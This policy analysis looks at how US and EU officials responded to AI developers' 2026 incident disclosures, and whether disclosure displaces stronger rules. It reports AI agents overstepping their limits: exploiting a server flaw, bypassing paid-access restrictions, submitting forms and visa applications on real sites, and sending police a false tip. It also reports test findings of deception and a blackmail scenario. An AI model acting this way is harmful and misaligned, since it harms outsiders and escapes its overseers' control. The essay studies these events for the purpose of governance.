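On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further incidents. Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassed restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code. One model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. According to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, another had filed one visa application with the State Department in May and 19 in August.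 The department processed none of them.

Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that Anthropic had cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it was confident it could monitor and control its agents. The company announced this step when it disclosed the incidents, so public reaction to the disclosure cannot have caused it. The new cases came from a review that Anthropic had begun in July, but it did not discover them until late September, which suggests that the first round of fixes had left gaps in its monitoring.

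The White House responded the same day. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier, told all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this the task force's first "action". The task force said the process was "not optional" but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored it.

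The task force explicitly linked its order to Anthropic's disclosure, which makes this the best-documented case of an admission leading to official action. But the task force was new and may have been looking for an early chance to assert itself, and it had already secured a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers.

The White House issued a reporting order after the October cases but not after the July break-ins, which Anthropic considered much more serious. The severity of the incidents therefore does not explain the response. In October, however, some of the affected websites belonged to the government.

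US officials have also acted without an admission from the developer. In June 2026 the administration took steps that sent some Claude models offline. It had threatened export controls after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A report from Amazon then raised further concerns. A source familiar with the administration's side said Anthropic had at first denied there was a real problem, while a source close to Anthropic said the company had withdrawn the organisation's access without needing a threat.

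Anthropic faced a harsher response when others raised the concerns than when it reported the visa applications itself. That could mean officials are more lenient towards companies that confess. But the June dispute also involved national security and poor personal relations, so this one comparison is not enough to establish that.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed greater deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

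OpenAI could have released GPT-6.1 with a system card describing these faults. Its decision not to is evidence against the strongest version of the behavioural claim, that developers treat disclosure as a substitute for fixing a problem. But the tests led to that decision, and the public learned the results because of it, so the case offers little evidence of how disclosure affects the company.

OpenAI had other reasons for caution. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and the FTC was already investigating the company. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to make the same decision.

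### The prospectus

Anthropic warned of existential risk in its S-1 and conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company went ahead with the offering. It amended the filing on November 2 and again on November 10, when it told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based that judgement on the overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

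Investors' reactions to the existential warnings in Anthropic's filing are difficult to measure because the company had no public share price beforehand. Researchers studying the Toxics Release Inventory could compare share prices before and after factories' emissions became public. Anyone who had followed Anthropic also already knew about its warnings. The filing described past incidents too, including break-ins that lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so even a clear reaction would be hard to attribute to the existential warnings.

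According to Almazora, Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had held off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of building one, for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is right, a general concern about risk can lead to a costly decision, though nothing suggests that the warnings in the prospectus caused the delay.

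### What US and European regulators asked

Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC's investigation became public on September 30, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed incidents. On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. Anthropic's October 9 report can at most have hastened these demands, because the investigation was already under way and OpenAI received one too.

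Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to *Scoop* (Curi, 2026). The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the marketing material would let it compare what the companies told customers with their own records. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, though it had planned to question AI executives before the S-1 appeared. The FTC can compel evidence in its open investigation, which may or may not lead to a lawsuit.

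The European Commission has not gone as far. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the July break-ins, covering security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The office had judged the documents that the companies voluntarily disclosed to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Those disclosures still gave the regulator specific events to ask about.

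As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of annual sales, but it exempts research. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

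Both regulators began their inquiries with the companies that had reported break-ins. A developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to report, so these inquiries could discourage other developers from searching theirs. A duty to report incidents reduces that problem only if regulators can also detect companies that fail to investigate.

### Incidents, test results and general warnings

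Official responses did not depend only on how specific the disclosure was. The blackmail result included a specific scenario and a measured rate, but it led to no known inquiry.

| Disclosure | What it described | Developer's response | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmail, May 2025 | Test result | Worked to remove the behaviour from later models | None known |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Harm to an outsider | Slowed or paused some work | FTC and EU inquiries |
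| Anthropic's three break-ins, July 2026 | Harm to outsiders | Paused tests and strengthened containment | FTC and EU inquiries |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test result | Withheld the model | None known |
| Claude's use of real websites, October 2026 | Actions affecting outsiders | Cut internet access in internal evaluations | White House reporting order |
| Existential warnings in the S-1, October 2026 | General risk | None tied to the filing | None known |

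Of the six disclosures, only the three that described something that had happened to an outsider drew an official response. If the three responses had fallen at random, the chance of this pattern would be one in 20. But the two sets of July break-ins led to the same inquiries, so they are better counted as one case. That leaves two responses among five cases and raises the chance to one in ten. Both figures also depend on the sample being representative, but these cases are well known partly because officials reacted to some of them.

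Other disclosures could change the pattern. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that two models had shown "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in some tests, including small contributions towards chemical weapons (Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026)). In August, it revealed that contractors had held 133 million chats with models whose bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The August case would be an especially useful test of the pattern because it was a real lapse but not a break-in at another organisation.

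Even a larger sample would not show that general warnings reassure officials. Regulators usually need to suspect a violation before they can demand documents, and a break-in is more likely to raise that suspicion than a probability of extinction is. The S-1 was also less than six weeks old in early December, whereas the Commission made its requests more than two months after the July break-ins. Governments had other reasons to worry about AI in the summer of 2026. Before either company disclosed a break-in, the Trump administration was already debating how to respond to models that could find security flaws.

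The developers' responses fit the behavioural claim poorly. Moral licensing would predict that developers would make less effort after admitting a risk, but they took precautions after test results as well as after incidents. However, nobody can observe how much they would have done if they had stayed silent.

### Whether disclosure displaces stronger rules

Disclosure might also reduce the pressure on lawmakers. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made this argument about disclosure rules in general in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They contend that such rules depend on three difficult tasks. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, firms have to present it well, and the public has to read, understand and use it. If each task independently succeeded 70% of the time, the rules would work about a third of the time.

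Ben-Shahar and Schneider think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it is politically easy. After a scandal, people demand action, and a disclosure rule meets that demand at almost no cost to the public budget. Supporters of free markets and of consumer protection can both accept it, because it informs buyers and leaves them free to choose. Firms have less reason to fight it than a ban or a design standard. If the rule fails, lawmakers can require better or longer disclosures. Meanwhile, the problem appears to have been dealt with, and a more expensive but more effective rule becomes harder to pass.

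The cigarette warning of 1965 fits this account well, because Congress adopted a mild label and blocked stronger ones in the same law. The AI laws fit it less well. California's governor vetoed the liability bill SB 1047 before the legislature passed the disclosure law SB 53, so SB 53 cannot have caused the veto, though it may have reduced interest in trying again to pass a liability bill. Illinois is a closer match, since legislators passed SB 315 without an earlier bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous models. But that ban might have failed even without a disclosure bill as an alternative.

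Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about ordinary people who face unfamiliar decisions, such as patients and borrowers. Many of their criticisms apply to a chatbot user who will never open a system card, but they apply less well to documents that specialists read. Anthropic acted on OpenAI's July announcement within days, and the EU's AI Office studied both companies' published accounts closely enough to find them inadequate.

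Supporters of disclosure reply that lawmakers need facts before they can write stronger rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommends transparency and incident reporting partly to build that evidence. It cites tobacco companies, which delayed regulation by concealing their own research. On this view, a disclosure law can be a first step towards a safety standard instead of a substitute for one.

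The October events support part of this reply. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had filed the visa applications, and the White House issued a broader reporting order the next day. But the order required more disclosure, the pattern Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise, and did not set a standard for how developers must contain their models.

Facts also have little effect if nobody has the power or the will to use them. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had years of injury data on table saws and proposed a safety standard, but then withdrew it. The European Commission already has the power to fine AI developers, but if the research exemption covers tests like those in July, the Commission could have a full account of the break-ins and no rule to enforce against them.
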